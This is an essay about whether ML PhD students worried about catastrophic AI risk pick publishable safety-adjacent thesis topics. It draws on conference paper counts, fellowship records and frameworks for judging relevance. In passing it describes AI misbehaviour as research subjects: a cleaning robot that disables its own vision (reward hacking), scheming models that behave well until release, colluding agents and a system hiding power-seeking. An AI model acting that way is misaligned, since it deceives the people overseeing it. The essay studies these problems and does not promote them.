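# Safety-adjacent research topics as career hedges for machine learning PhD students

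## The choice a safety-minded PhD student faces

Some doctoral students in machine learning worry about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. They also need a thesis topic that examiners will pass and employers will recognise. One such student, early in her second year, might be choosing between two proposals. The first is to try to build tests that catch scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The second is to study calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives answers with 80 per cent confidence.

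The student thinks scheming matters more than calibration, but she knows that calibration has a settled literature and standard test sets, while the scheming project could end after two years without a result that reviewers believe. If she picks calibration for that reason, she is making a career hedge, which means giving up some expected effect on her main goal to protect herself in case jobs, funding or her own beliefs turn out differently than she expects. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how the degree works.

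### What a PhD rewards

Computer scientists who received doctorates in the United States in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from entering the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. A student who started in September 2026 and kept that pace would finish around May 2032. American students take classes for the first two years, while a British PhD usually lasts four years in total, according to *Machine Learning PhDs*, a guide from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

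The student has to produce papers in those years. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, written by a doctoral student in the field, advises treating a thesis as two or three major contributions, each roughly a paper. The papers that count in machine learning appear at the main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which fill the role of journals in other sciences. The student wants to be first author, which normally means having done most of the work. On the American timetable, she has under four years of research to produce these papers. A topic that takes eighteen months to yield its first publishable result uses up two-fifths of that time.

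One interviewee in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of publishing habits among computing researchers, said that getting a job takes three or more papers from top conferences. That is one person's impression, not hiring data, but employers do ask for papers from specific conferences. An advertisement on the NeurIPS site for research scientists, apparently in quantitative finance, asks for a strong record at ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS or similar venues, or else contributions to open-source research. The firm presumably has no interest in scheming, but it looks at the same publication record that a safety team would, so papers on safety topics can also help a student get a job outside safety.

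*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that credentials matter little in machine learning and AI safety, noting that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. This is an argument against the degree more than against papers, since it recommends building a portfolio of good work instead. The 80,000 Hours review of careers in technical safety research agrees that most jobs don't require a PhD, but calls the degree practically the default for research leads, who set a project's direction.

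In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan think the incentives of advisors and students align reasonably well, because an advisor's reputation rises with the student's. The advisor therefore wants the student to produce recognised first-author research and get a top job. Neither depends on whether the research bears on catastrophe, so an advisor with no interest in that question will tend, in good faith, to steer the student towards calibration.

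A student can resist the steering. Gleave and colleagues say that a hands-off advisor will allow almost any topic, and that three to five years of more or less guaranteed funding is enough time to try at least two risky agendas. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also promises near-complete freedom in many cases. But both pieces were written to persuade people to apply, and Gleave reports having had unusual freedom. A student whose stipend comes from a medical imaging grant will have less. Gleave and colleagues also concede that many students waste this freedom on safe, incremental work.

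They also argue that a PhD trains students well to predict whether a project will succeed, but poorly to judge whether its success would matter for safety. By her fourth year, the student will know which of the two proposals would have led to a conference paper sooner. She may be no better than when she started at judging which was worth pursuing, unless she has sought out people who argue about that.

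### Core problems and their neighbours

Scheming is one of the clearest examples of a core problem, one that people try to solve chiefly because failure could be catastrophic. Calibration is part of uncertainty estimation, the methods for estimating how likely a model is to be wrong. That makes it a safety-adjacent topic, meaning an established research topic that makes AI more reliable, fair or understandable and may also bear on catastrophic risk. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail, usually goes in the same group. So do fairness research, which measures and reduces AI systems' unequal treatment of people, and much of interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally.

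The dispute over which topics belong to AI safety is partly about what the field is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a topic count. Under what they call the Safety Conception, the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broader Safety Conception, which covers both of the student's proposals and even a thesis on biased hiring software. Under the Catastrophic Conception, she would have to argue that calibration belongs.

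Other writers define safety research to suit other purposes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, counts adversarial robustness and interpretability as safety work and warns that tying the field to existential risk shuts out researchers who come to it from elsewhere. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted conference papers by a much narrower definition, which puts robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models into a separate class called reliability. They acknowledge that this is a choice of definition, and one they dislike. They adopted it because AI companies' own safety frameworks use it, and they argue that it leaves out racial harm for reasons unrelated to severity. The researcher Andrew Critch separates safety in general from "existential safety".

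Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the borders of a discipline affect who collaborates, who counts as an expert and what gets funded, so a PhD student whose thesis passes as "safety" may well have more opportunities. But the label doesn't show whether, for example, a better-calibrated model is any less likely to scheme. Work without the label may matter too. 80,000 Hours thinks academic research on interpretability, adversarial examples and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) could be highly relevant to catastrophe even when nobody presents it that way.

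### What the hedge protects against

"Hedging" covers at least three separate worries, and a topic that answers one of them can be useless against another.

The most obvious worry is that the student will finish the PhD and find neither a safety job nor a grant. 80,000 Hours warns that technical safety roles can be very hard to get. Calibration research is a good hedge against this because it is also useful to employers outside AI safety. A hospital, for example, wants to know when its diagnostic model's predictions are uncertain.

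She might instead (b) be wrong about the danger itself, or about timelines, her estimate of how many years remain before AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic or to replace human researchers. If the danger turns out to be small, a calibration thesis keeps its ordinary value, and so does one on fairness, since discrimination is a problem even without superintelligence. But fairness may be a shaky answer to (a). Silva and Oduro describe research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion as under attack, so a student who relied on that job market could change her mind about the danger, still have a valuable thesis, and have nowhere to work.

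Timelines are harder to weigh. Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years, a path that looks unattractive if transformative AI arrives within five years and much better if it takes ten. One commenter on their post objected that "within ten years" includes next year. Another replied that if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's research, they could still achieve more in half the time.

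Suppose the chance of AI making further research pointless is the same every year, with a half-life of h years, so that there is an even chance it has happened by year h. Suppose also that a student achieves nothing useful during a five-year PhD. Over a long career, the PhD then increases her expected useful output if it multiplies her later yearly output by more than 2^(5/h). That threshold is about 1.4 for a half-life of ten years, 2 for five years, and about 3.2 for three years. A PhD that tripled her yearly output would therefore be worth doing if the half-life were at least a little over three years.

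The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the five years produce nothing. Another commenter pointed out that a student who does safety research during the PhD loses far less, and 80,000 Hours likewise says that doctoral work can be as good as anything the student would have done elsewhere. The assumption is therefore too harsh for the scheming thesis, though by the student's own standards it is nearly right for a calibration thesis chosen purely as a hedge. Short timelines thus count against the adjacent topic more than against the PhD, and calibration gives her no protection if AI arrives sooner than she expected. She could still leave the program. 80,000 Hours considers it relatively easy to drop out on news of that kind, although *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that the advisor may take it badly.

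Worry (c) is being wrong about which technical problems matter. According to 80,000 Hours, people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, and a newcomer should probably doubt her own agenda too. For example, scheming might prove easy to prevent, and the main problem might be that people cannot check the work of models more capable than themselves. The natural hedge is to work on a second core problem, scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise a model on tasks its supervisors cannot judge directly. But an oversight thesis is little help if the safety organisations and funders run out of money. Calibration research hedges against (c) only if the danger turns out to be systems that are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, because a scheming model's reported confidence might also be false.

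Students can easily confuse a hedge against unemployment with a hedge against choosing safety research that turns out not to work. A student who chooses calibration because "nobody knows what will work" is worried about the second risk, but her choice mostly protects her against the first.

### How the overlap arose

One paper did much to make calibration count as a safety-adjacent topic. In the mid-2010s the best-known warnings about advanced AI came from outside machine learning, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many researchers treated the subject as fringe. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalls that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared such worries to fretting about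 overpopulation on Mars. A student who proposed a thesis on controlling superintelligence would probably have struggled to find an advisor.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, rewrote the worry as ordinary machine learning. They wrote about "accidents", unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and argued that nobody needs extreme scenarios to discuss these productively. A fictional cleaning robot carries the examples:

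- It knocks over a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask the owner about every object before throwing it out (scalable oversight).
- It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning (safe exploration).
- It brings habits from a factory floor into an office (robustness to distributional shift).

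The paper suggested experiments that a student could start on for each problem. Dario Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum in an interview that the aim was to find a middle ground between a scattered technical literature and the far-future thinking of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the earlier paper with turning those philosophical concerns into a technical agenda.

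The student's second proposal comes more or less from Amodei and colleagues' discussion of distributional shift, in which a developer trains a model on data from one distribution, p₀, and deploys it on another, p*. They wanted a model that often performs well on p* and can detect when it is performing badly. As a first project, they suggested a speech recogniser, trained on a standard dataset, whose confidence would stay accurate on noisy and accented speech even where its transcriptions did not. This is a calibration project, which they presented as safety research. They listed fairness, security and transparency as related problems. Scheming is not one of their five main problems, though their example of a robot that covers up messes comes fairly close.

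The agenda appealed to people with different motives. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the problems as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper as a guide to the research that the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder worried about advanced AI, would be most excited to support. The funder was not impartial, since four of the paper's authors were its friends and technical advisers. Still, a student could now write a single paper that a conference would publish and such a funder would pay for.

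In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei argued that safety work should be worth doing as machine learning research even for someone who ignored the long term, because that grounds it in experiments and makes it more likely to be useful later. Transparency and adversarial examples were two of the areas he wanted to see grow. Asked why altruists should do what industry wants anyway, he replied that this research is more valuable in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. If he was right, students give up little by hedging this way, because the most useful thesis is often also the most publishable. He was predicting where useful work would be found, and had no results yet to support the prediction.

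By 2026, as safety papers make up a growing share of the papers Silva and Oduro counted at leading conferences, the student's question has partly shifted from whether to choose safety or a neighbouring field to which safety topic to choose.

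## Do students and papers bunch in the publishable topics?

Safety papers at the main conferences bunch in a few topics. Nobody seems to have measured whether students who worry about catastrophe bunch there too.

The evidence on papers is good. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

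The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as safety. There were nine in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of that year's papers. The share was 1.5 per cent in 2023, then rose to 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, when two conferences alone accepted 999 safety papers. More than nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly reflect very recent publishing habits.

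### What the conferences accept

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what people want, has 457. Adversarial robustness has 298, and there are 286 papers on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. These four topics make up 73 per cent of the safety papers.

Scheming and deception has 34 conference papers, about one-nineteenth as many as interpretability. Control, the attempt to get safe work out of a model that may be acting against its developers, has nine. There are five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

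Silva and Oduro analysed a wider sample of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: the three main conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. They screened the abstracts with a language model, then used a longer prompt to score how central the safety concern was to each candidate paper. They dropped the candidates in which it was a side note, about three in ten, which left 2,182 papers. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent of those.

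| Topic | Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
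| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

*The table omits some smaller topics. Percentages are shares of each count's safety papers.*

Silva and Oduro point out that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example) and biorisk have only 28 papers between them, or 1.3 per cent. The three-conference count covers fewer venues but has 101 papers on the same four topics, or 4.3 per cent.

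The choice of venues can't explain the higher number, because adding seven venues can lower a topic's share but can't remove papers. The difference in years explains some of it, since 43 per cent of the three-conference safety papers come from 2026, which Silva and Oduro left out. If the same percentage of the 101 papers came from 2026, about 58 would remain after removing that year. To get down to 28, at least 73 would have to be from 2026. This is possible, since scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost nothing, but it would be a very steep rise.

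The rest of the gap probably comes from the classification rules. Silva and Oduro removed side-note papers, which may explain part of it. They also had a topic that the other scheme lacks, harm and trustworthiness evaluations, and its 91 papers may include some of the capability tests. The two counts also seem to have sorted papers on attacks on models differently, since their shares for adversarial robustness and red-teaming differ widely but add up to 25 per cent in both.

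The two counts have similar totals, but they are not independent confirmation of each other because they mostly cover the same papers. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, they include exactly the same number of accepted papers at the three main conferences. Both also relied on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and used nearly identical classes, so any gap in the definitions probably affects both.

Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a model from another family, which agreed on the broad topic group for 85 per cent of the papers compared. With a 15 per cent error rate, a topic with 14 labelled papers could easily have twice that number in reality, but it is unlikely that several hundred papers on scheming were mislabelled.

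A larger problem for the student is that the table omits her calibration proposal, because Silva and Oduro class calibration as reliability, along with the robustness of narrow vision models. They put fairness under ethics, where fairness and discrimination alone has 1,778 papers, more than sixty times as many as control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined. The safety counts therefore understate how much is published on neighbouring topics. *Mind the Gap!*, which mapped the split in co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers, used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and uncertainty. Some of the papers it classed as safety also appear in Silva and Oduro's collection, and they put only 27 per cent of these under safety and 31 per cent under reliability.

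Some of the crowded topics are more than safety-adjacent. Many people would call alignment training a core problem, and some would say the same of interpretability. Scalable oversight, the core problem that the student might have picked instead as a hedge, has 164 papers at the main conferences, more than scheming, control, model organisms, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined. Work aimed at preventing catastrophe can apparently get through peer review in fair numbers.

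### How the mix has changed

A PhD lasts long enough for the popular topics to change. In 2020, interpretability and related work on understanding models made up 55.9 per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied. By 2025 that share had fallen to 32.5 per cent, while the share on attacking, testing or constraining models had risen from 18 to 60 per cent. Silva and Oduro connect this change to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack and a reason to build safeguards.

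Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. Its output stayed about the same while the rest of safety research grew, although Silva and Oduro say that it almost disappeared. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so those percentages amount to about six conference papers in the earlier year and eight in the later one. In 2025, a student interested in the subject was much less likely than in 2020 to get a reviewer who worked on it.

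The three-conference count differs in the early years, with adversarial robustness as the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtaking it in 2023. The difference is probably due to Silva and Oduro's rule about vision models, which most robustness researchers studied at the time. With so few papers, a rule like that can change which topic ranks first.

Interpretability's lead predates both counts. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 per cent of a sample of results were relevant. Interpretability, together with explainable AI, was the biggest source of growth. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system) got much less attention, and the paper describes both as more focused on long-term goals.

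That looks like the same bunching six years earlier, but the comparison is loose. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers in their results than any other journal, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the common keywords. Much of this literature was about explaining an ordinary classifier to its users, and its writers had probably never considered that a model might deceive someone.

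The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research, used an even broader definition. Its report *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of AI research. They averaged 28 citations each, against 16 for AI articles in general. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the averages at 33 and 16 for 2017 to 2022.

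These figures are mostly about adjacent topics, so they don't prove that safety papers get noticed. The prominent clusters in the earlier edition included algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and neither average measures how often people cite papers on scheming. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were the biggest producers in the later edition, and papers from such places may get cited more whatever their topic.

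### Who writes these papers, and why

Hedging by worried students would produce many interpretability papers, but so would simple interest in the topic among thousands of people with no particular worry about catastrophe.

In the three-conference count, a paper has a tie to a safety organisation if its full text lists an author's affiliation with one, or thanks one or its funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or 16 per cent. By the count's own estimate, the search missed about a tenth of affiliations, and including them would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 per cent. Safety organisations are publishing more every year, but most of the growth in safety papers comes from elsewhere.

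Much of the bunching may therefore come from people who never had the worry. For example, a company researcher may study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) because customers keep finding them, without having given up a more important project to do so. But a missing tie is weak evidence about motive, because a worried student who lives on an ordinary university stipend and thanks only her advisor would also show no tie.

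We can tell little from the totals about which topics researchers with ties work on. Of the safety papers since 2019, about 600 have a tie and 630 are outside the four biggest topics (interpretability, alignment training, robustness and red-teaming). So every tied paper could be outside those four, though that is very unlikely. Scheming, control and model organisms have only 48 papers between them, so more than nine in ten of the tied papers must be about other topics.

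Surveys also suggest that the worry is uncommon among AI researchers as a whole. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked researchers an open question about what worried them most. Of 3,718 responses, 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk and 4.0 per cent mentioned alignment and control. These figures underestimate how many researchers have the worry at all, because someone who fears extinction can still name misinformation first. The worry may also be more common among students, since *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that academics with less experience are more sympathetic to it.

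The same overview mentions academics who thought the problem important but felt unqualified to work on it, or wanted more literature first. Such a person might well end up working on calibration. She would be avoiding the core problem because she doubts she could help, which is not quite a career hedge. Choosing problems because they are tractable would produce the same bunching.

### Work that never reaches a conference

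Both counts leave out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much of the work on core problems appears. Juric and colleagues noticed this in 2020 and warned that publishing in blogs and their comments makes people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects reasons why safety researchers don't publish papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is far too slow for work on the newest models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects a takeoff within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities also said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, or that they didn't know how to write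 a machine learning paper. Some companies also restrict what their staff can publish.

So the nine control papers are a poor measure of how much work people do on control. If the best work on scheming appears in company reports and on forums, the student will have plenty to read and people to argue with, but she will still need papers that a hiring committee recognises.

Both studies counted only accepted papers. The conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions overall, but neither study gives a rate by topic, which matters more to her than the totals do. A topic may have few accepted papers just because few people submitted any. If 40 teams had submitted papers on scheming and 34 had got in, her risky proposal would be one of the safest in machine learning, but if 1,000 had submitted, it would be one of the riskiest.

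### What fellowship holders worked on

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from fellowships for PhD students interested in AI's long-term effects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published short biographies of 41 fellows in five yearly classes. The table sorts the fellows by the research they described when they won the award. "Alignment" means work on giving AI systems the right goals, or on training them for questions that people cannot answer. "Adjacent" means mainly robustness, fairness, interpretability or reliability, and "general" means everything else. The sorting is rough, and another reader would put several fellows in different categories.

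| Class | Fellows | Alignment | Adjacent | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The 2018 list in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* includes one student working on reliable and fair systems, another on interpretability, and a third who had built a poker program that beat top professionals. In the 2019 class, only Smitha Milli clearly fits under alignment, for work on learning what people want when their behaviour is irrational. The next year Open Philanthropy chose Dan Hendrycks, who studied how models perform in unfamiliar situations and was also building tests of their alignment with human values. Sorting students by topic would put him under only one of these, although he worked on both.

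The small 2021 class included Tan Zhi-Xuan, who worked on inferring people's goals from a model of how they reason, according to Open Philanthropy. In the 2022 class, eight of the 11 fellows whom Open Philanthropy described were working on alignment. Five of those eight also held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, which requires recipients to work on existential safety. Of the other six fellows in the class, three were working on alignment.

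Before 2022, then, most Open Philanthropy fellows were not working on alignment, even though their funder was worried about advanced AI. That doesn't mean they were all hedging. Open Philanthropy selected for academic excellence as well as interest in AI's long-term impact, and told fellows to use their own judgement about which research was valuable. The poker researcher may have thought that strategic reasoning mattered most, or may not have been very worried. Fellows also had several years of funding, so they had less reason than other students to hedge against a shortage of money. If hedging is common, it should be more common among students who didn't win the fellowship.

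The other fellowship is weaker evidence of what students would freely choose to study, because it screens applicants by topic. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* excludes work such as removing racial bias from predictions of reoffending, unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Interpretability work qualifies to the extent that it helps people analyse whether a system's later behaviour could be catastrophic.

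Even so, the papers the Future of Life Institute lists as results include many on publishable topics. Stephen Casper, one of the 15 fellows it names, contributed work on red-teaming and jailbreaks. A lab run by another fellow, Zhijing Jin, contributed papers on political bias and content moderation, as well as others on safeguards and cooperation between AI agents. Fellows evidently have plenty of freedom to choose their topics after applying under a strict definition.

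Casper is also one of the few people in this position who have publicly explained their choice. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Stephen Casper* describes him as an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible, with a fellowship for research on interpretable and robust AI. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, he called part of his reason for working on interpretability "kind of boring and unremarkable". Lots of people were interested in it and he already had experience, so it was easy to continue. He told Effective Thesis, which coaches students on choosing research topics, that his coding skills, his interests and the projects open to him had led him to adversarial vulnerabilities and interpretability.

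That sounds more like how most people end up with a thesis topic than like hedging. According to Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner*, Jenner won the same fellowship in the same year for research on aligning even very powerful AI systems, and he too had previously worked on interpretability, in his case of reward models. A count of papers would have put the two students' early work close together, whatever each hoped to achieve.

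### A study that would settle it

Existing surveys mostly ask about beliefs and leave out the thesis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) went to 1,090 people, around 100 of them PhD students, and had a response rate of 10 per cent. If the students replied at the average rate, about ten of them answered. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their demographics, personalities and views on alignment. A doctoral student in organisational psychology, in *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers*, set out to interview AI safety researchers about how they find meaning in their work. Those interviews could turn up stories of hedging, but they couldn't show how common it is.

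*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* comes closest in method. In interviews, AI researchers heard the argument that advanced systems might pursue the wrong goals and said whether they found it valid. The paper compares their answers with their research fields, taken partly from Google Scholar. A study of PhD students would need to make the same comparison and also ask what they would rather be doing.

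Researchers would have to ask that question before students choose a topic, because someone three years into an interpretability thesis has a strong motive to believe that interpretability is the most important problem. They could ask each new student how worried she is about catastrophic risk, which problem she thinks matters most, and which she would work on if a good job were guaranteed whatever she published. Two years later they would record the topic she chose, her advisor's field, and the source of her stipend. People who didn't know her earlier answers would classify the topic.

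If students are hedging, the topic they say they would choose if guaranteed a job should differ from their thesis topic. The difference should be larger for students with insecure funding, and it should remain after accounting for advisors who dictate the topic. The comparison also needs students who don't worry about catastrophe, because they too give up projects they love for ones they can publish. If they do so just as often, the bunching is common to PhDs in general and has little to do with safety.

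A moderate sample would be enough. Suppose that 50 per cent of worried students and 30 per cent of the others end up on a topic they would not have chosen with a guaranteed job. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need a little over 90 students in each group. At a 10 per cent response rate, it would have to invite about 1,900 students, plus extra to allow for those who drop out before the two years are up. The Future of Life Institute already publishes profiles that ask researchers why they care about existential safety and what they work on. Some of those who answered are PhD students and could form part of a pilot sample. The pilot would also need students who applied to safety programmes and were turned down, because they have the most to hedge against.

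Two easier checks could come first. The topic labels for all 2,328 safety papers at the main conferences and the papers' ties to safety organisations are public, so anyone could compare the topics of papers with and without a tie. ICLR also keeps rejected submissions public, so a researcher could run the same classifier on them and check whether reviewers reject papers on scheming more often than papers on interpretability.

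## How to test whether a topic bears on catastrophic risk

A student choosing between research on calibration and scheming can apply four tests to both proposals, since the number of papers on a topic doesn't show whether it matters. The first test takes about an hour and the others longer. Each has a serious weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so a topic that does badly on several is probably a poor choice.

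### Score usefulness, education and neglect separately

In 2020 Critch scored ten research areas for people thinking of moving into work on existential safety, his term for keeping AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. He gave each area separate marks out of ten:

- **Helpfulness** is how far the likely results of the research would reduce the risk, whoever ends up using them.
- **Educational value** is how much a researcher who cares about the risk would learn by working in the area.
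- **Neglect** compares technical progress so far with the progress Critch thinks is needed, so a fashionable area can still be neglected.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

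Calibration has no row of its own. The closest row is out-of-distribution robustness. Amodei and colleagues discussed calibration under that topic, which they called robustness to distributional shift.

Agent foundations gets a 3 because Critch thinks people could easily misuse its results, but he also thinks it does more than any other area on his list to expose bad assumptions about the risk. That is the most useful thing about agent foundations, and a single overall mark would hide it. A student could reasonably spend a term reading agent foundations and then write her thesis on something else.

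Critch gives robustness a 1 because he predicts that companies, which need AI that works in unfamiliar conditions before they can sell it, will fund the research whatever safety-minded students do. He expects companies to use the results mostly to release more AI sooner. He adds that robustness researchers seldom think about the society their systems will enter. He also gives a 1 to preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, because he expects companies to use it mainly for products and advertising.

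Fairness and interpretability do better because of what Critch calls governance demand, the social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects. Legislators rarely require what looks impossible. A company can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the solution is ten years of research away, but not as easily once researchers have published a method that works. Critch therefore wants computer scientists to guess what governments will want over the next 10 to 30 years and start working on it early, without exaggerating how complete their solutions are.

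On this argument, a good fairness paper helps show that governments can regulate AI at all. Interpretability should also help institutions cooperate by letting them see how each other's AI systems work. Critch called it a safe and valuable career move for new researchers, though he expected its neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030. The main conferences have since accepted hundreds of interpretability papers. More papers don't necessarily mean more progress, but a student starting now should probably assume a neglect score closer to 2.

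The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the robustness score in the comments. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed add up to some threshold. Better robustness research would then lead it to release a system that is more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch's argument holds only if the company waits for a fixed level of reliability, so that better research just makes the release earlier. Critch accepted this description of his view, but replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that he treats it as roughly the only factor.

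Christiano's other objection is more relevant to scheming. Developers can test a model only before they release it, but they need to know how it will behave afterwards. He described this as basically the problem that robustness research tries to solve. He thought many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. A scheming model that behaves well until release would fit that description.

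Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used the governance argument to dispute the low score. He argued that most demands on AI will be vague, such as that it must not trick people into thinking it is human. Engineers would have to decide which behaviour counts, train the system to avoid it, and make sure it does so in every situation. The last step is robustness research. Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about which risks companies would deal with unprompted.

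A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment company doubted that regulators need to wait for technical research. Regulators already make such companies document how they develop and test their products, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. They could regulate powerful AI the same way without any new method.

The dispute between Critch and Christiano is at least partly empirical. If AI products have become more reliable at release as robustness methods have improved, a mark of 1 is too low. Neither offered data. Critch describes his marks as entirely subjective and made with almost no deference to other researchers, and they predate ChatGPT. The three headings are more useful now than the marks. A student can fill in her own marks and ask someone who disagrees to do the same.

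### Write out the path from result to reduced risk

A mark of 3 for helpfulness doesn't show which assumptions produced it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a form with 15 questions that brings them out. Seven call for written answers:

- How should the work reduce existential risk from advanced AI?
- Which hazards or failures would it affect directly?
- Which contributing factors would it affect indirectly?
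- In what future scenario could this line of research prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life?
- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How could it speed up capabilities or bring the danger closer?
- What else is uncertain?

The other eight items are checkboxes for warning signs. Four concern the research itself: fragile results, a task at which no practical system could do much better than people, dependence on human reliability, and a conflict with commercial pressure. The rest concern overlap with capabilities, such as whether the work also helps with general reasoning or planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer determines whether a piece of work is relevant.

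Whether most safety-adjacent topics bear on catastrophic risk depends on their indirect effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika take the question about indirect effects from safety engineering, where investigators have largely stopped looking for a single root cause of an accident. A chemical plant may explode partly because its operators had heard so many false alarms that they ignored a real one. Research that makes alarms more trustworthy reduces this danger indirectly. In their view, requiring every paper to show a direct link to a catastrophe would exclude a lot of useful work.

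They filled in the form for their own paper on anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything a model has seen. The direct effects they list include detecting malicious use, AI systems that collude, and goals that emerge unexpectedly. The indirect effects include better monitoring and incident reports. One of their scenarios involves an AI system that hides that it is seeking power. They also note that anomaly detection could help a totalitarian regime entrench itself.

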